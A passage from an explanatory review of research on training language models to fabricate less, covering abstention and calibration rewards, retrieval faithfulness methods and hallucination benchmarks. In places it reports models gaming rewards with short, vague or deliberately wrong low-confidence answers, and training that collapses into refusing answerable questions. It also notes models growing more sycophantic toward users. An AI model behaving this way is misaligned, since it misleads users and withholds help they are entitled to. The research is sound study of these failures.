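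These results are direct evidence for the incentive that Kalai and colleagues describe. Llama had abstained on 14.8 of every 100 questions. The two-valued reward eliminated these abstentions, adding 4.6 right answers and 10.2 wrong ones per 100 questions. The three-valued reward cut wrong answers by more than half in Llama and by almost four fifths in Qwen. It also reduced right answers, by only about one per 100 questions in Llama and by four in Qwen.

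Training with TruthRL's three-valued reward also left Llama with more right answers and fewer wrong ones than R-Tuning, a supervised method that fine-tunes on "I don't know" labels. On school mathematics, which was absent from the training data, the R-Tuning model declined to answer 91% of the problems, while the TruthRL model declined 3% and solved slightly more than the original model.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. The figures below are for Llama on CRAG, this time with retrieved documents. The thresholds follow from the rewards.

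| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

The model abstained more as the threshold rose, as the theory predicts. Wei and colleagues prefer a reward of 0 for abstaining because it gives the highest score when they subtract wrong answers from right ones. That score uses the same values as the reward, so the choice suits cases where a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. If the score subtracted three points for each wrong answer, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would score highest.

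**Rewards that depend on the group.** The three-valued reward worked less well in *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), where the same two assistants were trained on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Abstentions rose rapidly at the start while correct answers fell. With the smallest batch size, 64, Llama ended up abstaining on every question. When every answer in a group is an abstention, all of them earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and learning stops.

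They trace this "abstention trap" to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Such groups dominate early in training, and the three-valued reward always favours abstention in them. KARL instead bases the reward on whether any answer in the group is right. If at least one is, right answers earn 1, while wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If none is, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1. Training has two stages. In the first, half of the questions use the ordinary reward, which treats abstentions as errors, so that the model keeps trying to answer.

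| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen2.5-7B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0 | 23.0 / 44.5 / 32.5 |
| Two-valued reward | 56.3 / 43.7 / 0 | 37.0 / 63.0 / 0 |
| Three-valued reward | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 | 11.9 / 5.1 / 83.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6 | 26.3 / 24.2 / 49.5 |

KARL gave more right answers and far fewer wrong ones than the untrained model. Compared with the three-valued reward, it gave more right answers but also more wrong ones. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones puts KARL ahead of the three-valued reward on Llama (26.0 to 23.4) but behind it on Qwen (2.1 to 6.8). Gao and colleagues use a score that penalises heavy abstention more, and KARL scores higher than the three-valued reward on both models by that measure.

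A calculation shows why KARL answers more often. Suppose a group contains *k* other attempts, each right with probability *p*. Abstaining earns 1 only if all of them are wrong, which has probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. Before normalisation, answering therefore pays when

$$
p > (1-p)^k
$$

The threshold is about 20% with seven other attempts and 50% with only one. So while the model still attempts most questions, KARL encourages answers that are more likely wrong than right.

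The table also suggests why studies disagree about whether RL increases fabrication. The two-valued reward eliminated abstention in both models. Llama had rarely abstained before training, and it gained enough right answers that its wrong answers fell by 12 points. Qwen had abstained on a third of the questions, and its wrong answers rose by 19 points. Wrong answers also fell for Llama and rose for Qwen on each of three other datasets. So the same reward can reduce fabrication in a model that already answers nearly everything and increase it in one that often abstains.

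When Gao and colleagues used only the two-valued reward in the first stage, Llama stopped abstaining and did not start again in the second stage, as Goldberg's point implies.

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, object that the three-valued reward fixes the threshold for answering at 50% however hard the question is. They estimate difficulty from *p̂*, the share of the group's attempts that are right, and propose a reward of 1 − 2*p̂* for abstaining. Using this reward directly changed the group's average and weakened the push towards rare correct answers. TIAR therefore calculates advantages with the usual three-valued reward, then adds 1 − 2*p̂* to the advantage of each abstention. In the example about Cork, one attempt in three is right, so the advantage of "I don't know" rises from 0.30 to 0.63.

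This doesn't change the threshold. The average reward for answering is 2*p̂* − 1, so the proposed reward for abstaining is higher only when *p̂* is below one half. TIAR strengthens the incentive to abstain below that threshold and to answer above it. The results are consistent with such a modest change. On AbstentionBench, Llama scored higher on abstention with TIAR than with the three-valued reward on 17 of 31 datasets, with almost the same accuracy. Pan and colleagues ran each method only once, so 17 out of 31 could easily be chance.

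### Rewarding honest confidence

A reward can also keep the model answering every question but make it state how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. If *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

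$$
R = z - (q - z)^2
$$

The second term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have long used to grade probabilities. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true probability. To see why, suppose that the answer is right with probability *p*. The average reward is then

$$
p - p\,(1-q)^2 - (1-p)\,q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2
$$

The last term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so honest confidence is optimal. The reward is then *p*², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so the model also does best by giving that answer.

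| True chance of being right | Stated confidence | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 0.20 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.36 |
| 30% | 90% | −0.27 |
| 30% | 30% | 0.09 |
| 0% (deliberately wrong) | 0% | 0 |

The last row matters because a model can deliberately answer wrongly and report zero confidence, which would earn a perfect score if the reward contained only the Brier term. Adding 1 point for a correct answer removes this incentive, but the same fix doesn't work for every proper scoring rule. With the logarithmic score, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, so a deliberate error scores higher, at 0. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds 1.

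Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions with paragraphs supplied, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs to create uncertainty. They also tested on six other datasets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense. Calibration error below is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other tests: accuracy | Other tests: calibration error |
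|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary RL | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR made the model's stated confidence far more informative with almost no loss of accuracy. After ordinary RL, the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. If the model had no better way to tell them apart, a penalty for wrong answers would have done little to help it avoid them.

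The calibration reward by itself doesn't reduce the number of wrong answers. The RLCR model still got 38% of the HotpotQA questions wrong, and someone has to use its confidence to withhold or flag those answers. This lets the developer choose the confidence threshold after training, and set a different one for medical questions than for trivia. However, a calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tests is too large to take the model's confidence percentages at face value. Training a separate model to predict whether an answer is right also reduced the calibration error on HotpotQA to 0.07, but it requires running two models.

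### When training ends in a model that always abstains

Che and colleagues explain how a penalty can drive a model to abstain even on questions it can answer. Let *a* be the probability that the model attempts a question. Its average reward is *a* times the value of answering, (1 + *c*)*p* − *c*. The model controls *a* through a raw score *v*, and the derivative of the reward with respect to that score is

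$$
a\,(1-a)\,\big[(1+c)\,p - c\big]
$$

The bracket has the right sign, positive when the model should answer and negative when it should abstain. If every question had its own score, the model would learn the right choice for nearly all of them. But a network uses the same weights for many questions, so an update for one question also affects the scores of others.

In one of Che and colleagues' simulations, half the questions are easy, with a 90% chance of a right answer, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. The penalty for a wrong answer is 4.5, so answering has a positive expected reward only when the chance of being right is above 82%.

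| Behaviour | Reward on an easy question | Reward on a hard question | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 0.45 | −3.40 | −1.48 |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer only easy questions | 0.45 | 0 | 0.23 |

The hard questions push more than seven times as strongly as the easy ones, so the shared part of the score falls and the model stops answering both. As *a* approaches zero, so does the factor *a*(1 − *a*), and the easy questions can no longer push the model back towards answering. The average reward rises from −1.48 towards 0 as this happens, so the training curve appears to show improvement.

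Developers often add a KL penalty to keep a model close to its earlier version. Che and colleagues prove that the penalty's pull on *v* contains the same factor *a*(1 − *a*) as the reward signal, so it fades along with that signal and may not prevent collapse. Under their "collapse law", the average reward approaches zero roughly in proportion to 1 divided by the training time. Collapse requires three conditions: answering everything loses points on average, questions share a limited internal signal, and the model can abstain.

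Che and colleagues tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-1.5B with trivia questions, in a mixture chosen to meet the first condition. The first token had to be either a signal to answer or a refusal. On 500 held-out questions that the model could answer, the median probability of attempting an answer fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model still got 94% to 97% of them right, so it had kept the knowledge. In a control, they removed the reward signal from the hard training questions, and the median stayed at 1.000. In a single run, the 7B model also stopped answering within ten steps, but it began answering again after more than 6,000 steps.

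The theory fits the trouble Gao and colleagues had. Their untrained Llama got more questions wrong than right on Natural Questions, so it lost points overall if it answered everything. TruthRL avoided collapse, perhaps because answering all of its training questions would have given a score closer to zero. Very hard factual questions are risky for larger models too. Che and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark, AA-Omniscience, on which at least 33 of more than 36 leading models scored below zero when one point was deducted for each wrong answer.

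GRPO can cancel the effect of the penalty's size because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose the model abstains on seven answers in a group of eight and attempts one. The advantage of that attempt is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the value of the penalty *c*. When attempts are this rare, training behaves as if the penalty were 1. A developer who set *c* to 4.5 so that the model would answer only above 82% confidence gets a threshold of 50% instead. This does not affect the rewards in TruthRL and TIAR, which already use a penalty of 1.

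The proposed repair removes abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and the developer withholds low-confidence answers only after deployment. The reward closely resembles RLCR's, but gives correctness a weight *w*:

$$
R = w\,z + 1 - (q-z)^2
$$

When the model reports its confidence honestly, its average reward changes with *p*, its chance of answering correctly, at a rate of *w* − 1 + 2*p*. If the weight *w* is 0, this rate is negative for every question with *p* below one half, so the model can earn more reward by getting worse at hard questions. If *w* is above 1, the rate is positive for every question. RLCR sets *w* to 1, which gives the model an incentive to improve on every question except those it has no chance of getting right.

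With a weight of 2, the share of questions on which the 1.5B model's confidence cleared the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. In a single run, the 7B model reached 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. These results come from the same model family and from short questions whose answers a program can check. Che and colleagues used a small trained classifier to read confidence from the model's internal activations, so they did not test whether a model can learn to state its confidence reliably in words.

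## Does giving the model source documents prevent fabrication, and does it need training to use them?

A model that abstains avoids fabricating, but the user still has no answer. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) instead supplies the missing fact by searching a collection of documents, or the web, and giving the model relevant passages along with the question.

Thulke, Kemmler and colleagues (2025), in *Listen to the Context*, describe a system of this kind for questions about climate change:

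1. The developers collect 756 reports and papers and cut them into short pieces.
2. An embedding model turns each piece into a vector, so that texts on similar subjects have similar vectors.
3. When a question arrives, the embedding model turns it into a vector too, and the software finds the five pages that match it best.
4. From these pages it takes the five best-matching snippets, each 115 tokens long.
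5. The software puts the snippets into the prompt, and the model writes its answer one token at a time, as it would without them.

The model can still ignore the snippets in the last step, because its next-token probabilities depend on both the snippets and what it learned in pre-training. It no longer has to recall the fact, but it has to find it in the snippets and notice when it isn't there. The main risk therefore shifts from failing to recall the fact to giving an answer that isn't faithful to the snippets.

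Suppose a user asks when Lili Boulanger died. The correct year is 1918.

| What the passage contains | The model's answer | Faithful? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her career, but no year of death | 1920, from memory | No | No |
| Her career, but no year of death | 1918, from memory | No | Yes |
| Her career, but no year of death | "The passage doesn't say" | Yes | Yes |
| The year 1918 | 1920, from memory | No | No |
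| The year 1920, by mistake | 1920 | Yes | No |

In the first two rows, the passage is about the right person but lacks the year needed to answer the question, so the model supplies one from its weights.

Thulke and colleagues asked ClimateGPT 7B, a climate-focused language model built on Llama 2, about the purpose of the Global Stocktake, a review of progress under the Paris Agreement. The source snippets supplied to the model described the purpose, but its answer added that the review was scheduled to begin in 2023, which the snippets did not mention. The researchers concede that some users might find the year helpful, but no user could confirm it from the snippets.

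### Training answers that say more than their documents

Thulke and colleagues asked 334 open-ended questions to find out how much each model relied on the snippets, and had GPT-4o check every claim in the answers. The table shows the share of claims that the snippets support. The first column covers answers the model wrote without seeing the snippets, so any agreement there is coincidence.

| Model | Without the snippets | With the snippets |
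|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24% | 67% |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 25% | 48% |
| ClimateGPT 7B | 25% | 30% |
| ClimateGPT 7B Faithful+ | 27% | 57% |

The original ClimateGPT hardly used its documents. Llama 2 Chat comes from the same base model and did much better, so the researchers suspected ClimateGPT's fine-tuning data.

Some of that data paired a question and passages with a human answer. The writers, who were not climate experts, gave only web addresses for their sources, and a program later picked the passage that seemed most relevant. In the 2,368 open-ended examples of this type, the passages supported 43% of the claims in the answers. Training with cross-entropy loss taught the model to write the unsupported 57% as well. Schulman's argument about unknown facts applies here, with the passages in place of the model's memory. Becker and colleagues draw the same parallel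 with their own method, which filters answers by what the model knows.

Thulke and colleagues then removed the non-experts' examples with added passages, about 4% of the data, and repeated the fine-tuning. The resulting model, Faithful+, raised the share of supported claims from 30% to 57%. When they also removed 1,160 examples in which the user's prompt contained the text to be summarised or rewritten, the share fell to 49%. The answers in those examples were 90% supported, so training on faithful answers about a text in the prompt seems to help the model stay faithful to retrieved passages.

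The removed group also included about 1,000 examples whose answers were 91% supported, so the experiment shows the effect of dropping a mostly unfaithful dataset. A cleaner test, which the researchers suggest as a next step, would keep the questions and find passages that support the whole answer.

Other tests also showed improvement. On questions about climate policy, the share of supported claims rose from 44% to 58%. A separate detector found no unsupported words in 34% of the new model's answers, compared with 6% before and 73% for GPT-4o. The exact percentages are less certain, because the main check agreed with human experts on 94% of the answers they called faithful but only 30% of those they called unfaithful. Some of the experts' labels were doubtful. Thulke and colleagues did not measure whether the more faithful answers were as helpful.

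### When the document contradicts the model's memory

A model can fall back on memory when the document has a gap or when it conflicts with what the model learned in pre-training. In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained models to follow the document in such conflicts.

The researchers started with facts about well-known people and things, which the models almost certainly knew. They had GPT-4 write a passage containing each fact, then replaced the key name with a false one. In one passage, the English footballer Bobby Moore became an American. Each passage came with a question and two answers, one that follows the passage and one that gives the real fact. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer the answer that follows the passage.

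The table shows how often each model gave the passage's false answer to questions about a single fact. The special prompt presents the passage as somebody's opinion and tells the model to answer accordingly. SFT uses only the answers that follow the passage.

| Model | Original | Special prompt | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5% | 77.3% | 63.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8% | 32.7% | 36.9% | 69.7% |
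| Mistral 7B | 39.3% | 60.3% | 39.4% | 78.6% |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0% | 58.0% | 24.8% | 74.3% |

SFT on the preferred answers changed almost nothing, but DPO, which also trains on the rejected answers, had a large effect. On harder questions that combine several altered facts, the DPO models still followed the passages only 47% to 55% of the time.

Whether this is an improvement depends on the documents. A company that retrieves its current price list wants the model to use the list over what it learned in training, but someone searching the web would prefer that it notice a false claim, such as that Bobby Moore was American. In every training pair, the preferred answer repeats a falsehood that the model could have corrected, so the method also trains the model to repeat false claims from documents.

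The scoring has the same bias, because a reply that mentions the real fact counts as a failure even if it does so to point out that the passage is wrong. GPT-4o followed the passages in 12.1% of cases. Bi and colleagues treat this as a deficiency, but some of the replies counted as failures may have been useful corrections.

They checked for damage with TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and scores moved by about two points at most. That test supplies no passages, so it shows that the models kept their own knowledge but not that they would rely on it when a source is false. The researchers also did not test the method extensively on ordinary retrieval, where most passages are accurate.

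Passages can also contradict one another, so an answer that is faithful to one may be unfaithful to another. A rule that the model should always follow the document doesn't help it choose between them. The training sets for these methods mix relevant and irrelevant passages, but none is designed to teach a model how to handle sources that disagree.

### When the documents lack the answer

Search often fails to find the answer. In *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, Song, Sim and colleagues (2024) gave models the five best passages for each question in several datasets. The passages contained at least part of the answer to 610 of 948 questions in ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, and to 295 of 1,000 in QAMPARI, whose questions have many answers. A model that relies entirely on its documents should decline to answer the other questions.

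Their method, Trust-Align, teaches models to decline when the documents fall short and to cite a supporting passage for each statement otherwise. They combined about 10,000 questions with relevant and irrelevant passages to make some 70,000 prompts. A fine-tuned Llama 2 7B made at least one of five errors on about 41,000 of these:

| Error | Number of answers |
|---|---|
| Missing or inaccurate claims | 14,783 |
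| Answering when the documents lack the answer | 13,067 |
| Redundant citations | 12,656 |
| Citations that don't support the statement | 9,592 |
| Refusing although the documents contain the answer | 8,786 |

An answer can contain several errors. The researchers kept the worst half, about 19,000 answers, as rejected examples for DPO. If the passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question, the preferred answer was a refusal. Otherwise, GPT-4 assembled a preferred answer, with citations, from known correct claims.

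They measure success with a score that averages three parts:

$$
\text{Trust-Score} = \tfrac{1}{3}\big(F1_{\text{refusals}} + F1_{\text{answers}} + F1_{\text{citations}}\big)
$$

The score measures whether the model answers and refuses the right questions, how many correct claims it gives that the passages contain, and whether citations support their statements. Llama 3 8B trained with Trust-Align scored 12.6 points higher on ASQA than FRONT, an earlier method for training models to cite. The gap was 36.0 points on QAMPARI and 17.7 points on ELI5, a set of questions that need long explanations. Trust-Align had an advantage because its training questions came from the same three datasets and its training pairs targeted the errors that the score penalises.

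The part of the score that measures correct answers improved less consistently. It rose for all models on QAMPARI, but for only five of nine on ELI5 and two of nine on ASQA. Song and colleagues attribute this to the untrained models' use of memory, which can produce a correct claim without the passage. If so, strict grounding also prevents the model from giving some correct answers it could have produced from memory.

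**Training the model to detect its own additions.** A model may also need a clearer internal signal that it is leaving the document. Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026), in *RAGognizer*, add a small network, called a detection head, to a middle layer. For each token *t* of an answer, the head estimates the probability *h*_t that the token is unsupported. Training minimises two losses together:

$$
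\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t) \;-\; \lambda\sum_t \big[d_t\log h_t + (1-d_t)\log(1-h_t)\big]
$$

The first sum is ordinary cross-entropy on the answer. In the second, *d*_t is 1 if the token is unsupported and 0 if it is supported, and the loss is small when the head predicts these labels correctly. With λ set to 1, both losses have equal weight. The detection loss also changes the LoRA weights in the layers below the head, which pushes the model to represent supported and unsupported tokens differently.

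The questions concern Wikipedia facts from after May 2024, which Llama 2 could not have learned in pre-training. Half of the prompts contain the passage with the answer, and the rest contain similar passages without it. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the unsupported tokens. The table shows results for Llama 2 7B Chat, with refusal rates calculated from the paper's other figures.

| Measure | Original | SFT on correct answers | With the detection head |
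|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate | 57.0% | 43.8% | 13.3% |
| Answerable prompts refused | 10% | 58% | 4% |
| Unanswerable prompts refused | 36% | 75% | 87% |

Plain SFT seems to have taught the model to refuse, but not when to refuse. The paper reports that this model hallucinated on 61% of the answerable prompts, but it answered only 42% of them, so the 61% must include some unwarranted refusals. The two training methods may also have used different answers, because the detection loss, as written, requires answers with unsupported tokens, while plain SFT used only correct answers.

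The benefit was much smaller for the newer Qwen3 4B, whose rate fell from 5.6% to 3.6%. The version tested dates from July 2025 and may have learned some of the facts in pre-training. Llama 2's share of well-formed answers fell slightly, from 99.9% to 98.4%. Ridder and colleagues did not check other abilities, such as reasoning.

They also tested the detection head on a different dataset. When a passage contradicted the model's memory, the head rated an unfaithful answer as riskier than a faithful one about 94% of the time. Without a passage, it rated false answers as riskier than true ones only 69% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Learning to detect departures from a document therefore only partly helps detect fabrication from memory.

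### Using documents to set the reward

Documents can also reduce fabrication in a model that never sees them. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) trains a model with RL to answer from memory. A second model, Qwen3 32B, compares each answer with web pages. The answer earns 1 point if the pages contradict nothing in it and 0 otherwise. A KL penalty keeps the trained model close to its original version.

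This reward differs from those with a penalty for wrong answers, because "I don't know" earns as much as a correct answer. By the reward alone, a model could do no better than to abstain on everything. Only the KL penalty gives it a reason to keep answering. In theory, the best probability for an answer *y* is

$$
p^{*}(y) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}
$$

where *p*_ref is the original probability, *r* the reward and β the strength of the penalty. Correct answers and abstentions are multiplied by the same factor, and their proportions to each other stay the same. In the invented example below, the factor is 50.

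| Question | Right: before → after | Wrong: before → after | "I don't know": before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly known | 50% → 89% | 45% → 2% | 5% → 9% |
| Almost unknown | 1% → 8% | 89% → 14% | 10% → 78% |

The model mostly answers the first question and mostly abstains on the second, although nobody labelled either as known or unknown.

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on real user requests that call for facts. The first two rows below give answers per 100 questions, calculated from the reported error and abstention rates and the accuracy on attempted questions. GPQA is a difficult multiple-choice science test.

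| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA: right / wrong / abstained | 20.4 / 71.2 / 8.4 | 18.0 / 26.8 / 55.2 |
| GPQA: right / wrong / abstained | 48.8 / 50.0 / 1.2 | 44.2 / 28.3 / 27.5 |
| Biographies: true / false claims per answer | 8.8 / 21.2 | 8.6 / 5.0 |

The model stopped giving about a tenth of its right answers and far more of its wrong ones. When the researchers told it to guess on every question, its accuracy was about the same as before, so it had not lost the knowledge. Across biographies and WildHalu, the average share of false claims fell from 61.9% to 37.5%.

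An alternative reward based on the share of supported claims lowered this rate almost as much, to 40.6%. But the model also learned to write safe generalities, and its score on AlpacaEval, which compares answers to general requests, fell from 54.7 to 42.2. With the all-or-nothing reward, the score fell only to 53.9. Rewarding general quality as judged by a language model raised the share of false claims to 65.4%.

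A model can also exploit the all-or-nothing reward by writing short, vague answers, which are more likely than long ones to be free of errors. When the KL penalty was too weak, the model wrote very short answers with little information. Chen and colleagues also stopped training if the score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%, which helps explain why the model kept those abilities.

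The quality of the documents matters here too, because the reward penalises only contradictions with the web pages. A fabricated detail that none of the pages mention is not penalised. If a page is wrong, a correct answer can earn 0. If two pages disagree, any definite answer may contradict one of them, which favours saying nothing.

### How often models with search still make things up

Search reduces unsupported statements in recent commercial models, but many remain. *HalluHard* (2026) tests models in 950 multi-turn conversations about law, medicine, research and programming. The models must cite sources for their factual claims, and an automatic judge reads the cited pages in full. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and just over 30% with it. GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode also hallucinated in about 30% of cases with search.

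Newer models have replaced both, and the benchmark is deliberately hard, so the rate on everyday questions is probably lower. The test also can't distinguish errors caused by poor search results from errors where the model adds to good results, and better search would fix only the former.

Search may not help models cite academic work correctly. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models and found that between 14% and 95% of their citations were invalid, depending on the model. Turning on online search had no consistent effect. The paper attributes the invalid citations to gaps in the models' knowledge of the literature, but search should be able to fill many of those gaps, so the models may also have used the results poorly.

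Adding a citation to a prompt can make a model hallucinate more. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) gave seven models true and false claims, with or without a citation. Averaged over both kinds of claim, real and fabricated citations each increased hallucination. With true claims, even a real citation increased it in six of the seven models, by up to 15.6 percentage points. With false claims, the effect varied by model. A fabricated citation reduced hallucination in the Llama, Claude and GPT-5.4 mini models, by 6.5 points for Claude and 13.9 for Llama, perhaps because it led them to check the claim more closely. The experiment used citations rather than whole documents, so it doesn't show how the same models would treat a false passage.

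## Do deployed models fabricate less, and is training the reason?

Most of the experiments so far changed one thing in a small open model. For the large commercial models people use, outsiders have only test scores and whatever the developers publish. The scores improved a good deal between late 2025 and late 2026, but they rarely show why.

### What AA-Omniscience counts

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark of factual recall with questions on business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version launched in October 2026, gives three main figures for each model. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The hallucination rate covers only the other questions:

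$$
h = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partly correct} + \text{not attempted}}
$$

The net score runs from −100 to 100. It rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores abstentions, so a model with equal numbers of right and wrong answers scores 0.

The hallucination rate excludes correct answers, so a model that gets most questions right can still have a high rate. A model that attempted every question and got 95% right would have a rate of 100%, because all its other answers would be wrong. A model that gets few questions right can also have a very low rate. In June 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' list was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, judging by its name. It presumably answered few questions correctly, but it declined to answer nearly all the others.

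People easily misread the figure. Hacker News' *GPT-5.5 hallucinates 3x more than MIT-licensed GLM-5.2*, a forum discussion from the same month, quotes rates of 86% for GPT-5.5 and 28% for GLM-5.2, an open model. In April, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model Artificial Analysis had tested, at 57%. Together, these figures imply that GPT-5.5 failed to answer 43 of every 100 questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 86% of those, or about 37. GLM-5.2 would have given a third as many wrong answers only if its accuracy had been about the same. If its accuracy had been 25%, it would have given 21, a little over half as many.

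At the start of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy (68%), Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score (54), and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate (4%). If the net score is right answers minus wrong ones per 100 questions, we can calculate the remaining figures for two of these models from the published ones. The results below are rounded.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or not attempted | Hallucination rate | Net score |
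|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 54 |

Fable gave nine more right answers than Carbon and about 17 more wrong ones. Argon had a rate of 4%, and its net score was not among the three highest, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

Top scores on this test have clearly improved. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. A year later the best score was 54, even though version 1.1 had dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Still, not every popular model abstains when it should. By the calculation above, Fable 5.1 answered wrongly on about two thirds of the questions it did not get right.

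### What developers measure themselves

OpenAI tests longer answers to realistic requests. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for its August models, describes three sets of prompts: factual requests typical of ChatGPT, conversations in which users had flagged errors by earlier models, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A language model with web access checks each answer, and OpenAI reports the share of claims that contain an error and the share of answers with at least one error. OpenAI deliberately chose hard prompts, so the rates do not show how often ChatGPT is wrong in everyday use.

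GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna replaced GPT-5.5 Instant. Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than Instant on all three sets. Luna made over 60% fewer on the high-stakes questions and about 30% fewer on the other two sets. The flagged conversations favour any new model because they consist of questions that an older one got wrong, so a new model that is no more reliable but fails on different questions will look better on them. This can't explain most of the improvement here, since both models improved about as much on the typical requests as on the flagged ones.

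GPT-6 Sol, released in September, made about half as many mistakes as its predecessor on flagged conversations, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026).

Company figures of this kind are hard to check. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of its largest model, GPT-6 Astra. The first copies gave hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A few hours later the page gave 2% and 9.4%, and it later returned to the original figures. Astra's rate was about a third of Sol's in the original figures and about a fifth in the temporary ones. Neither pair is comparable with Argon's 4% on AA-Omniscience, a rate that excludes questions the model answered correctly.

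Anthropic published a stricter test with Claude Opus 5.5. Models wrote financial reports, and an automatic checker examined every figure and citation. A single invented item failed the whole report (Exame, 2026). Opus 5.5 passed 16 of 18 attempts, and earlier models passed none. This all-or-nothing scoring exaggerates differences between models. If a report contained 100 figures and each had an independent 3% chance of being invented, about 5% of reports would pass. At 0.1%, about 90% would. The results show a real improvement, but the earlier models may have got the great majority of their figures right.

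### Invented references in newer models

A more independent check tested 50 widely cited behaviours of language models, taken from papers published between late 2022 and late 2025. It ran the original prompts on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. The newer models almost never cited academic sources that don't exist, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which summarises a report in the journal *Nature*. Nearly half of the 50 behaviours had mostly disappeared, on average about 16 months after the paper that described them. The analysis was a blog post and was not peer reviewed.

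The results for other behaviours were mixed. Models stopped overcomplicating simple mathematics about six weeks after a paper described the habit, so soon that the change was probably already under way. The habit of describing Black women as resilient far more often than other people lasted more than three years. Three tendencies became stronger, including approving of whatever the user prefers.

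The result on references is encouraging but narrow. In *GhostCite*, also from 2026, every model tested still gave many invalid citations, though much of the difference from the retest may be due to different models and prompts. The retest also reused published prompts, and developers may have trained on these or close variants. If so, models could still fabricate references when given unpublished prompts. Asking for references on new topics would be a better test of how models generally behave.

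Even if each model fabricates less, the total number of fabrications in circulation may not fall. Maxim Topaz, a researcher in medical AI at Columbia University, told *Nature* that fabricated references in scientific papers have increased since 2023, probably because more people use language models, including older ones.

### Training, search, reasoning and size

Developers say little about how they train against fabrication. The training section of OpenAI's August report lists the sources of its data (public web pages, material from partners, and text from users and human trainers) and describes filters for quality, personal information and harmful content. It mentions no reward for abstaining and no penalty for false claims. *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* says that OpenAI trained the two models with methods similar to Astra's and carried over the advances behind Astra's factuality. This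 credits training with part of the improvement but doesn't identify the methods, so outsiders can't tell whether they resemble TruthRL's three-valued reward, filtered training answers or something else.

Other changes often arrive in the same release. OpenAI claimed that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts, but The Verge reported that the new model was also better at judging when to search the web. A model that looks up a drug dose can avoid fabricating it without having a better memory or being more willing to abstain. GPT-6.2 Sol, which reached paying ChatGPT users in late November, raises the same problem. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* quotes release notes that describe it as better at finding information online.

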